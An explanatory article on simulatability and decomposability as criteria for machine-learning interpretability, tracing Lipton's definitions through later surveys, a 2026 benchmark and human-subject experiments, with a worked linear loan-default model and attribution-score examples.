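# Simulatability and decomposability as criteria for model interpretability

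## What do simulatability and decomposability require of a model?

Simulatability and decomposability are two criteria for whether a machine learning model is interpretable, meaning that people can understand how it works. A model is simulatable to the degree that a person can work out its output for a given input. It is decomposable if every part has a meaning that a person can understand. Researchers still start from the definitions of both criteria that Lipton gave in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark of interpretable models, sorts its candidate models by both criteria but describes the criteria more loosely.

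A model here is a function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which a training algorithm sets from examples of inputs paired with correct outputs. The model takes a list of input features, such as a borrower's debts or the pixels of a scan, and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the scan shows a tumour. A linear model multiplies each feature by a parameter called a weight and adds up the results. A decision tree puts the input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and a rule list is a chain of if-then statements. A neural network passes the input through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each layer. People often call the neural network a black box and the other three interpretable, and Lipton wrote largely to question that habit.

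### Transparency and post-hoc explanation

Lipton objected that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term. As he read them, some meant transparency, an understanding of how the model works, while others meant post-hoc explanations, which give people further information about a trained model and its predictions, often without revealing the mechanism. Post-hoc explanations of an image classifier include a heatmap of the pixels that most affect it and a list of past cases that it treats as similar to the present one.

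Human decision-makers are interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. People can give reasons for their decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision. The same can be true of software. Lipton describes a game-playing system in which a second model, trained on explanations from human players, explains the first model's strategy in words. Its explanations may sound right but misdescribe what the first model does.

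He adds that the division is not absolute, because some post-hoc techniques also address mechanism by trying to find out what particular parameters do. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) describes a spectrum from intrinsically interpretable models to post-hoc explanation. It places mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a network's behaviour to its internal features and mechanisms, between the two.

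### Lipton's definitions

Both criteria belong to transparency. Simulatability applies to the model as a whole. In the strictest sense, Lipton writes, a model is transparent "if a person can contemplate the entire model at once". He then gives a more practical version: starting from the input data and the parameters, a person should be able to "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". The person has the model itself to work with, numbers and all. (Later authors often mean something else, predicting the output from an explanation.)

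Lipton concedes that what counts as a reasonable time for a person to simulate a model is subjective, but argues that human cognition is limited enough for the ambiguity to span only several orders of magnitude. That range is still wide, since a minute and seventeen hours are about three orders of magnitude apart. Even so, simulating a network with a billion parameters would take longer than any limit in that range.

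Lipton notes that simulatability may come in two kinds, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work needed for a single prediction. The two can differ greatly in a decision tree. A full tree with ten yes-or-no questions on the way to each answer has 1,024 end points, so a person could follow any one prediction in a minute or two and still have no overview of the tree.

A model is decomposable when each of its parts ("each input, parameter, and calculation") "admits an intuitive explanation". Lipton's example is a decision tree node that corresponds to a plain description, such as all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. In a linear model, someone could describe each weight as the strength of association between a feature and the outcome, although such weights can be fragile, and even change sign, when the set of features changes. Because the inputs must also be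 intelligible, a model whose features are anonymous or are elaborate transformations of the original data is not decomposable, even if its arithmetic is simple.

Lipton says that this accords with the "intelligibility" of Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012), in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*. Their requirement was that users can understand what each individual feature contributes. They worked with additive models, which have the form

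$$g(y) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_n(x_n)$$

where $g$ is a fixed transformation of the output and each $f_i$ is a curve, a "shape function", of one feature alone. The curves can be as complicated as the data demand, but features may not interact. In a model of the strength of concrete, for instance, the cement curve came out close to a straight line, while the curves for water and age bent in complex ways. A reader can look at each plot and see what the feature does.

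However, intelligibility in Lou and colleagues' 2012 sense is not quite the same as Lipton's decomposability. The most accurate additive models in their experiments built each curve from many small decision trees. People read the plotted curve, so they don't need to explain every split in the trees. Such a model is intelligible in the 2012 sense, but it is decomposable in Lipton's sense only if a whole curve counts as one part. Lou and colleagues also remark that even linear models lose intelligibility once they have hundreds of terms. In Lipton's scheme, that is a loss of simulatability, since each weight can still have a clear meaning.

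Lipton's remaining notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure. For linear models, we can prove that training converges to a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep networks. Someone can understand a training procedure in this way and still know nothing about what the finished model does. In an earlier KDnuggets post, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, Lipton observed that people outside the machine learning community who ask for interpretability usually don't mean algorithmic transparency.

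### Both criteria on a three-feature model

Take an invented linear model that a lender might use to predict whether an applicant will default. Its features are the number of late payments in the past year, the debt ratio (debt as a fraction of the credit available) and the average age of the applicant's accounts in years:

$$z = -2 + 0.5 \cdot \text{late payments} + 3 \cdot \text{debt ratio} - 0.1 \cdot \text{account age}$$

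The number $z$ is a logit, the unbounded score that a classifier converts into a probability. The conversion is $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, so a logit of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a negative logit gives a lower probability.

An applicant has 2 late payments, a debt ratio of 0.4 and accounts that are 7 years old on average. Multiplying these values by their weights gives 1.0, 1.2 and −0.7. Adding these to the intercept of −2 gives a logit of −0.5, which is a default probability of about 38%. A lender who only needs a yes or no at the 50% mark can skip the last step, because a negative logit always means a probability below 50%. A person can do this by hand in under a minute, so the model is simulatable.

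Its parts also have meanings. Each late payment adds 0.5 to the logit when the other features stay fixed, which multiplies the odds of default (the probability of default divided by the probability of no default) by about 1.65. A rise of 0.1 in the debt ratio adds 0.3 and multiplies the odds by about 1.35. Each extra year of account age lowers the odds by about 10%. The constant −2 is the logit for someone with no late payments, no debt and brand-new accounts, which corresponds to a default probability of about 12%. The weights describe how the model makes its predictions and don't show whether late payments cause default.

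A small change can remove a model's decomposability without affecting its simulatability, or the reverse. Suppose the lender replaces the debt ratio with a number called "vendor score C", whose origin the vendor keeps secret. The prediction is as easy to work out by hand as before, but nobody can explain what the weight of 3 refers to. Or suppose the lender keeps the three features and adds 100,000 more, all with clear names. Each weight is still easy to understand, but the sum would take too long to work out by hand. In the blog post, Lipton raised the case of a linear model with a million features, as might occur in genomics, where the evidence for a prediction may be spread across all of them. A summary of the few largest terms would then be easy to read but would leave out most of what produced the prediction.

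### Why no type of model qualifies automatically

This is the core of Lipton's argument against judging interpretability by model type. He concludes that "neither linear models, rule-based systems, nor decision trees are intrinsically interpretable", because any of them can grow until a person can no longer follow it. A compact neural network may be more transparent than a long rule list. For example, a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output has eleven parameters, so a person can step through it much faster than through a linear model with five hundred terms.

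Beyond size, he grants that linear models are more algorithmically transparent than deep networks, but says they may be less decomposable. Deep networks tend to work on raw or lightly processed inputs with a clear meaning, while a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to reach similar accuracy. This trade-off doesn't arise when a linear model does well on the original features, as it does in many tabular problems.

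Trees have a related weakness. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) considers a tree that has to learn the boundary $y = x$ in a plane. Each question in an ordinary tree compares a single feature with a threshold, so the tree can only approximate the diagonal with a staircase. This turns a one-line concept into many if-then rules that are about as informative to a human as network weights. Each question in the tree still has a clear meaning, so the example counts against treating decomposability as sufficient for understanding, as well as against trusting trees to be understandable. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026), on models for financial decisions, makes the general point that a transparent structure does not ensure readability, because rule lists, trees and additive models all get harder to follow as they grow.

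The strongest evidence for the folk ranking comes from complexity theory. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares classes of models with yes-or-no features and outputs by how hard it is to compute answers to questions about individual predictions. One question is how few features would have to change to flip the prediction. Another is the smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are. A third is how many ways of filling in the remaining features give a positive output once some features are fixed.

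| Question | Decision diagrams (including trees) | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that flips the prediction | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of features that guarantees it | NP-complete | polynomial time | $\Sigma_2^p$-complete |
| Number of positive completions | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Polynomial time means that the computation required grows manageably with the size of the model. The other labels are for problems that most theorists regard as intractable in the worst case, with $\Sigma_2^p$ harder than NP. The problem in every row is easier for trees than for networks, and two of the three are also easier for linear models than for networks.

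These theorems don't really refute Lipton, because they describe how a computer's workload grows across a whole class of models, while his claim is about whether a person can follow a particular one. For a linear model with half a million features, a computer can quickly find the smallest input change that flips the prediction, but no human can simulate the model. Barceló and colleagues say they do not claim that theirs is the right notion of interpretability. Their table also gives some support to Lipton's insistence that any claim about interpretability first fix a definition, since the order of trees and linear models reverses between the second and third questions. According to a follow-up paper, *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025), combining just two linear models into one predictor makes such questions intractable unless the size of the models is limited.

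### Attribution scores on the same model

When a model is too large to step through, people often turn to attribution scores, a post-hoc method that gives each input feature a number for how much it contributed to one output. That contribution has to be measured against a reference. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use a baseline input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image for image models. They argue that people assign blame in the same way, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause.

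For a linear model, a feature's score is its weight times its change from the baseline. The table gives the loan applicant's scores against two baselines. One sets every feature to zero. The other is a typical applicant with 1 late payment, a debt ratio of 0.3 and accounts 10 years old, for whom the logit is −1.6.

| Feature | Value | Weight | Score against all zeros | Score against typical applicant |
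|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Debt ratio | 0.4 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Account age | 7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| Sum | | | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Each column adds up to the applicant's logit minus the baseline's logit: −0.5 − (−2) = 1.5, and −0.5 − (−1.6) = 1.1. This property is called completeness. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) note in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that it is also called "summation to delta" and "efficiency".

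The scores depend heavily on the baseline. Account age has a negative score in one column and a positive score in the other because seven years is old next to brand-new accounts and young next to ten-year-old ones, and neither column is wrong. All zeros is a riskier default. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that it can give counterintuitive scores, since what zero means for a feature can be arbitrary. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey such methods and conclude that all of them make assumptions of this sort.

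A feature's score also differs from its weight. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of future capital, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the amounts put into two investments. The weights show that an extra dollar adds far more capital in the second investment than in the first. But if someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the scores against a zero baseline are 105,000 and 10,000, and most of the capital comes from the first.

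Anyone reporting the scores also needs to state which output they add up to. The loan scores are complete for the logit, but no column sums to the change in probability, which rises from about 17% for the typical applicant to 38%. Sarpong and Commey use the logit as the output for classifiers with several classes, whereas Sundararajan and colleagues define the output on a scale from 0 to 1.

Completeness constrains only the total of the scores. Scores of 1.1, 0 and 0 for the loan applicant would satisfy it but misrepresent the model. They would lack faithfulness, which Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter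 of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model loses something. They would also apply the same tests to models claimed to be "inherently interpretable".

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes the idea testable. It counts attribution scores as faithful if they predict, within a set tolerance, how the output changes when someone alters the input, provided that training prepared the model for such alterations. The prediction condition is easy to check on the loan model. Changing late payments from 2 to the typical 1 lowers the logit by 0.5, exactly the score in the last column.

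Attribution scores can be complete and still mispredict the effect of removing a feature, even for a model as small as $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, an example that Sarpong and Commey use for another purpose. At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), two standard attribution methods both give each feature a score of ½. These scores are complete because they sum to 1, the change in output from the baseline. Yet setting either feature to zero lowers the output by 1, twice what its score predicts. For large networks, nobody can read off the right answer like this, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem in which different proxies can lead to different conclusions.

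Attribution scores meet neither of Lipton's criteria. They divide a single output among the inputs, whereas decomposability concerns the parts of the model itself. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) adopts both criteria as design requirements and rejects attribution on the grounds that it supplies neither the rules nor the computational steps behind a prediction.

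Scores matter for simulatability because the simulator, the person or program predicting the model's output, often sees them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as how well someone can predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. In the loan model, someone who knows that the model is linear can divide each score by the feature's change from the typical applicant, recover the weights 0.5, 3 and −0.1, and predict the outcome for every other applicant. But the same reasoning applied to $x_1 x_2$ gives two weights of ½ and a prediction of ½ at (1, 0), where the true output is 0.

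An explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

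## Do later authors mean the same things by these words?

Later authors only partly mean the same things by these words. They have kept the word simulatability, but they disagree about how it relates to decomposability, and some of them test explanations, whereas Lipton judged models. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 works, arranges Lipton's criteria as nested levels of transparency. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) puts simulatability beside sparsity (having few non-zero parameters) and modularity. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (Honegger, 2018) matches Lipton's terms to "global holistic" and "modular" interpretability. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposes forward simulation,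 an experiment in which people try to predict a model's output.

| Work | Simulating the whole | Understanding the parts | How the two relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | A person can step through the model in reasonable time | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation | Separate criteria |
| Barredo Arrieta and colleagues | A person can simulate the model or think about it as a whole | A person can understand every part without additional tools | Every simulatable model is also decomposable |
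| Murdoch and colleagues | The intended audience can simulate the whole decision process in their heads | People can interpret some meaningful portion independently | Separate, alongside sparsity |
| Honegger | A person can grasp the whole model at once | People can explain the parts, which rules out anonymous features | Two kinds of global interpretability |
| Doshi-Velez and Kim | People correctly predict outputs from an input and an explanation | No test of its own | Not addressed |

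### Are the criteria nested?

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues treat the three properties as levels, and a model drops from one to the next as it grows. A small decision tree is simulatable. Once it has too many questions to simulate, it is still decomposable because people can read each question. If it grows further and uses complex relations between features, it is only algorithmically transparent, meaning that people can still analyse it with mathematical tools. On this view, every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

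If we hide the names of all three features in the loan model, as the vendor score did for one of them, the arithmetic stays as easy as before, but none of the weights refers to anything a person can name. The model is then simulatable in Lipton's practical sense but not decomposable. This contradicts the nesting, under which every simulatable model is also decomposable.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues can avoid this problem because they require a simulatable linear model to have "human readable" predictors. The anonymised score fails that condition, so it no longer counts as simulatable and the nesting holds. But it holds only because they have written part of decomposability into the definition of simulatability. The word then no longer serves its original purpose, because someone could predict every output of the anonymised score correctly and the score would still not be simulatable.

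An additive model with 200 clearly named features, each with its own plotted curve, has readable parts, but nobody can hold 200 curves in mind. To make one prediction by hand, a person must read a value off each plot and add them all up, which takes about 33 minutes at ten seconds per plot. So the model fails the strict version of simulatability, and it also fails the practical version unless half an hour is a reasonable time.

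This model is consistent with the nesting, which allows a model to be decomposable without being simulatable. But together with the anonymised score, it shows that the criteria are independent, at least if simulatability means being able to work out the output. Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl (2020) already treat them as independent in *Interpretable Machine Learning*. They write that analysing a model's components requires a model that decomposes into interpretable parts, but doesn't necessarily require understanding the whole model.

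The place of algorithmic transparency in the nesting is even less certain, because the term has changed its meaning. Lipton used it to describe training. In that sense, a three-question tree can be a counterexample to the nesting too, since a person can follow the finished tree without knowing whether the training algorithm converges to a unique solution. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define algorithmic transparency as understanding the process by which the model gets from an input to an output. Anyone who can simulate a model understands that process, so the nesting becomes almost automatic. Yet they attribute deep networks' lack of algorithmic transparency to an opaque loss landscape (how the training error varies with the parameters), which again concerns training.

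Belle and Papantonis (2020), in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, adopt the input-to-output version. Their example is a model that finds the most similar stored case and copies its class. Their table of model types is a shortened version of the one in the 2019 survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, who count a rule set as decomposable when it is too large to analyse *without splitting it into small chunks*. Belle and Papantonis leave out the splitting, so their table, read literally, classes a rule set as decomposable when it is too large to analyse.

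### How many of the parts need a meaning?

Murdoch and colleagues call a model modular if people can interpret a meaningful portion of its prediction process independently of the rest. Additive models meet this definition, and neural networks with components that people can examine separately meet it to a limited degree. Lipton's decomposability is stricter and would exclude such a network if any part of it remained unexplained.

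Murdoch and colleagues also move the meaning of the inputs out of this criterion and into a separate one, feature engineering, which covers the construction of informative features. For example, the anonymised loan score fails Lipton's decomposability outright. In their scheme it is sparse and arguably modular, since its terms are added together, and its defect falls under feature engineering because the features mean nothing to the audience.

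They are stricter than Lipton on simulatability. The people for whom the interpretation is intended must be able to simulate the entire decision process *internally* for an arbitrary input, which seems to mean without pen and paper. They call this a very strong constraint that only models with few features and simple relationships can generally meet. Their example is a list of seven if-then statements that predicts whether a patient with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, will have a stroke within a year. Researchers learned the list from the records of 12,586 patients, and its accuracy was competitive. Honegger is stricter still, suggesting that a person of normal cognition can grasp a linear regression with at most two variables, or a tree with four end points. The three-feature loan model is too big by that standard.

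Inspecting a model can be useful even if nobody can simulate it. Murdoch and colleagues describe an additive model with some pairwise terms that predicted deaths among 14,199 pneumonia patients from 46 features. When researchers looked at its individual terms, they found that asthma *lowered* the predicted risk. The patients with asthma in the data had received aggressive care, which worked. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have given such patients low priority. The researchers found this error by reading one part of the model, without having to keep the other 45 features in mind.

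### From the model to the explanation

For Lipton, the person simulating a model works from its parameters. In forward simulation, Doshi-Velez and Kim give people an input and an explanation and ask them to predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. The explanation may be the model itself or a post-hoc account of a black box. They write that the evaluation should ideally depend only on the quality of the explanation.

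The experiment tests an explanation of a model, shown to a particular audience, and the result can disagree with Lipton's criterion in either direction. Suppose that training goes wrong and a network with a billion parameters approves every loan application. Nobody could step through its calculations, but anyone who has been told that it always approves will predict its output perfectly. Conversely, people who see the complete three-feature loan model for five seconds will probably get the answer wrong, although the model is as simple as before. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect time limits to matter in practice, because a doctor at the bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, whereas a scientist may have hours or days.

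The experiment also produces a score, such as 80% of outputs predicted correctly, with no natural cutoff above which a model counts as simulatable. Scores from different studies may not be comparable. According to *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), researchers have run forward simulation in many different forms and badly need a common procedure. In three earlier studies, for example, researchers explained the model and tested participants with the same data points, so the participants may have been able to answer partly from memory.

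The related term "counterfactual simulatability" now usually refers to a different task from the one Doshi-Velez and Kim described. In their counterfactual simulation, people see an input, the output and an explanation, and say what would have to change for the model to give a different, desired output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, the experimenters change the input and people predict the new output, which is easier to run at scale than asking people to devise changes. The tasks aren't equivalent, because someone might know one change that would get a loan approved and still be unable to predict the effect of most others.

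### Does being able to simulate a model mean understanding it?

*Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates* (2023) argues that a person may be able to work out every output of a linear model and still misread it. It rejects the claim that linear models are unconditionally interpretable, and traces that claim to a narrow definition of interpretability as computational simplicity.

People often take the path through a decision tree as the explanation of a prediction, but *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) reports that such paths can contain arbitrarily many redundant features. Even a tree with two tests can have a path with one. Suppose a tree predicts default if the applicant has more than one late payment, and otherwise predicts default if the debt ratio is above 0.5. For an applicant with no late payments and a debt ratio of 0.6, the path is "at most one late payment, and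 debt ratio above 0.5". The debt ratio alone is enough to determine the prediction, since the tree would also predict default if the applicant had more late payments. Someone can simulate this tree without error and still believe that the applicant's good payment record contributed to the prediction of default.

Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, a philosophical paper with the subtitle "Simple isn't easy", explains why such gaps arise. His subject is the function that a model computes: how its output behaves across all inputs. He grants that a tree's sequence of yes-or-no decisions is easy to grasp, but notes that this is a property of how the tree processes an input, while his question is whether people grasp the function. (Räz also takes Lipton's simulatability to mean that we can compute outputs efficiently. By that reading a linear model with 100,000 features would qualify, because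 a computer can add up the terms in an instant.)

Räz argues that people come to understand linear functions and trees differently. In a linear model, a given change in a feature has the same effect everywhere, so anyone who knows how the model behaves near one input knows how it behaves near all of them. With a tree, people can't infer the output in one region of the input space from the output in another, so they have to start from the whole partition, which the drawing of the tree helps them see.

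Räz finds four things that affect how well people can understand a function: the number of inputs, the size of the model, how nonlinear the effect of each variable alone is, and how complex the interactions between variables are. These trade off against each other. An additive model may have no interactions but very irregular curves, while a small tree has simple interactions. He therefore doubts that models have a single degree of interpretability, though he doesn't conclude that simple models are opaque or that the concept is ill-defined. He compares interpretability to mathematical proof, where different propositions need different methods but people can still check whether a given proof works.

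One reply to these objections is that nobody needs to understand a model in every respect. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, and Murdoch and colleagues call an interpretation relevant only if it gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote similarly considers opacity in medical models a problem insofar as it may undermine efforts to make sure that a model generalises or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together. So a borrower who wants to check the arithmetic of one decision may only need to step through the model, whereas an auditor looking for discrimination needs to know how it treats everyone.

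Some evidence suggests that the audience matters even for very simple models. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues cite a study of how to communicate logistic regression results, the type of model in the loan example. Users estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when they saw probabilities and in 46% when they saw natural frequencies, such as "38 out of 100 applicants". Doshi-Velez and Kim write that experts may prefer a larger model that confirms what they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

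The reply works against anyone who demands complete understanding. But if the criteria are relative to audience and purpose, "this model is simulatable" is an incomplete claim until someone adds for whom, in how much time and for what purpose. The reply also doesn't really answer Räz, who had already fixed the purpose (understanding the function) and still found two different ways to achieve it.

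### Does the 2026 benchmark measure the criteria?

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, published in January 2026, shows how researchers use these terms today. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods, nine for predicting numbers and seven for classification, on 216 datasets. Each method gets one label for its "primary" kind of interpretability:

| Label | Methods |
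|---|---|
| Simulatable | Decision trees, optimal sparse decision trees, symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data) |
| Decomposable | Linear and logistic regression and their variants, two kinds of additive model |
| Algorithmically transparent | Naive Bayes (which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent), k-nearest neighbours (which predicts from the most similar stored cases) |

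Each label applies to a method, whatever model the training produces. Linear regression counts as decomposable even on a dataset with three features, where a person could easily simulate it. Polynomial regression, which adds powers and products of the features, has the same label. With 20 features and powers up to three, it has 1,770 terms before the training algorithm drops the useless ones. Symbolic regression counts as simulatable, although its formulas may contain logarithms and sines that few people can work out by hand. The benchmark excluded synthetic datasets and those with too many missing values, among others, but it did not check that the features mean anything to a reader, as Lipton's decomposability requires.

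To keep the models small, the researchers limited ordinary trees to a depth of six, because deeper ones would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A tree of that depth can still have 64 end points, sixteen times as many as Honegger suggests a person can grasp. Neither limit comes from a test on people. To compare models within a family, the researchers counted the non-zero coefficients of linear models and the nodes of trees. They acknowledge that they did not quantify interpretability itself, because there was no accepted, objective measure.

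So the benchmark assumes the criteria without measuring them. Doshi-Velez and Kim criticised this practice in 2017, describing researchers who declare a class of models interpretable, optimise within it, and rely on a sense that "you'll know it when you see it". Doshi-Velez and Kim accept proxies such as sparsity mainly where earlier experiments with people have validated them. The benchmark also relies on intuition when it calls an earlier comparison's low ranking of decision trees counter-intuitive.

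This matters little for the benchmark's main results, on accuracy and training time, which would be the same under any labels. It matters more for what the authors call an "interpretability tax". They found that optimal sparse trees were much smaller than ordinary ones but took up to a hundred times as long to train. They did not test whether people can simulate or understand the smaller trees any better.

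## How large can a model be before people cannot simulate it?

Nobody has found a general size limit, but in experiments people make mistakes with models much smaller than the ones researchers usually call interpretable. In one study, nearly a quarter of participants gave the wrong output for a decision tree, and more than a third did so for a logistic regression with at most five features. In another, people who saw all eight weights of a linear model predicted its output less accurately than people who saw none. Any limit depends on how researchers measure size and on what people may do during the test.

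### Total size and work per prediction

Lipton's two kinds of simulatability correspond to two counts. The first is total size, the number of nodes or parameters a person would have to read to take in the whole model. The second is work per prediction, the number of steps needed to get from one input to one output.

The full tree from the first section, with ten questions on every path, has 2,047 nodes, but one prediction takes only 10 comparisons. Adding a question to every path roughly doubles the number of nodes but adds only one comparison per prediction, so a tree 20 questions deep has over two million nodes and needs 20 comparisons.

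A linear model uses every weight in every prediction, so a person simulating one with 100 features has to do 100 multiplications and 100 additions, counting the intercept. In a network with three inputs, two hidden units and one output, each hidden unit takes three multiplications, three additions and one use of the nonlinear function. The two hidden units together take 14 operations, and the output unit takes four more.

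| Model | Total size | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Complete tree, ten questions deep | 2,047 nodes | 10 comparisons |
| Linear model with 100 features | 101 parameters | about 200 operations |
| Network with three inputs and two hidden units | 11 parameters | about 18 operations |

The tree is by far the largest of these models and takes the fewest steps. The network is the smallest and takes less than a tenth of the linear model's work. But some operations are harder for people than others. People can tell at a glance whether a blood pressure is above 150, but most need a calculator to multiply −85 by −2.42 (a step in one of the experiments below).

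The relevant measure of a model's size depends on what someone wants to do with the model. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence lawyer who wants to check that a client's risk score is correct. If the model is a tree, the lawyer only needs to follow one path, while an auditor looking for discrimination may have to read the whole tree.

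*Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) makes the same distinction. A tree's depth limits how long the explanation of one prediction can be, and its number of nodes limits how long the explanation of the whole tree can be. The paper caps depth at six, as does the 2026 benchmark, whose trees can have up to 63 questions. However, each question in the paper's trees can involve a step-shaped function of one or two features, so answering six of them may be much more work than making six ordinary comparisons.

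In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) trained about 40,000 small policies, models that choose the next action in a game or control task, to imitate large neural networks. They used the time a policy takes to choose an action and its size in bytes as stand-ins for human effort. Before measuring, they rewrote the policies as plain code that does one operation at a time, because standard library code gave almost the same readings for policies with very different numbers of parameters.

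Trees ranked as more interpretable than networks when measured by time, but networks could rank above trees with a similar number of parameters when measured by bytes. This fits Lipton's distinction well, but no people took part, and a processor, unlike a person, multiplies two decimals about as easily as it compares them. Such measurements can rank models, but they can't show how large a model people can simulate.

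### Trees, logistic regression and small networks

Only tests on people can show how large a model can be before people cannot simulate it. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) describes earlier results on size and interpretability as limited and conflicting, partly because researchers had not clearly separated different aspects of interpretability.

Slack and colleagues tested simulation directly with 1,000 people recruited online. They analysed the answers of the 930 who got a simple addition question right and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a tree, a logistic regression and a neural network. The models had two to five features with meaningless names such as "a" and "b", so nobody could rely on outside knowledge. The tree came as a flow chart, and the other two came as worksheets with a blank for each multiplication and sum.

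Participants first worked out a model's yes-or-no output for one input. Then the researchers changed one feature slightly and asked for the new output, this time without blanks for redoing the arithmetic. They chose the inputs so that guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Output correct | Output after a change correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
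| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Random guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

People simulated all three kinds of model better than chance, which Slack and colleagues count as strong support for the simulatability of all three. That seems generous. If everyone who couldn't work out the output guessed, only about 54% of participants simulated the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network, even though the models were tiny and most people had a worksheet or flow chart that laid out every step. These estimates are rough, since some wrong answers must be arithmetic slips.

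Logistic regression may be easier to simulate than it appears from these numbers, because the worksheet had people convert the logit into a probability, which isn't necessary for a yes-or-no answer. The difference between logistic regression and networks on the first task was not statistically significant, perhaps because the two worksheets looked similar. After a change to the input, people did significantly better with logistic regression, while their answers for networks were not significantly better than guesses.

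The researchers also logged every operation as a computer ran each model, which gives a finer count than the one above. Each question in a tree takes three operations (fetching a value, checking whether the path has ended, and comparing), and the end point takes two, so a path of ten questions takes 32 operations.

People took longer as the number of operations rose. Some spent more than 30 minutes on a network, probably because they feared losing their payment if they gave up. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. People consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that users may struggle with models of more than 100 operations.

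I would not read much into the figure of 100 if it weren't for the shortage of alternatives.

No tree or logistic regression in the study needed that many operations, so the difficulty may come from networks themselves rather than the length of the calculation. In a tree, 100 operations would mean a path of about 33 questions, which nobody tested. The researchers had planned to include models with ten features but dropped them after pilot studies showed how long people took.

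Another experiment is consistent with the ranking by time. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people completed a set of five prompts significantly faster with a tree or a decision list than with a neural network.

### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Counting operations gives every step the same weight. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested which additions to a model slow people down most. They wrote sets of if-then rules by hand about the food that imaginary aliens like or the medicine they need, again so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed a practice round and didn't spend more than five minutes on any question.

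| Addition to the rule set | Extra time per question |
|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds |
| One more term in each rule's output | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds |
| One more new concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds |
| One more repetition of the input conditions | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds (not significant) |

A new concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. Adding one slowed people down about as much as adding five or six lines. The effect of concepts was significant for both food and medicine, whereas the effects of lines and output terms were significant for only one of the two.

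In a study by Lage and colleagues, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each concept every time than when the rules named it and defined it once. The researchers had expected the opposite. One possible reason is that a named concept makes people look in two places. If the result holds more widely, the two criteria can conflict, because naming the intermediate steps helps decomposability by giving each part of a model a clear meaning, but can slow down anyone simulating the model.

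None of these additions had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so they think participants handled any difficulty by taking more time. The longest rule sets had only ten lines plus definitions, so the experiments measured the effects of complexity within an easy range and didn't find the point where people start to fail.

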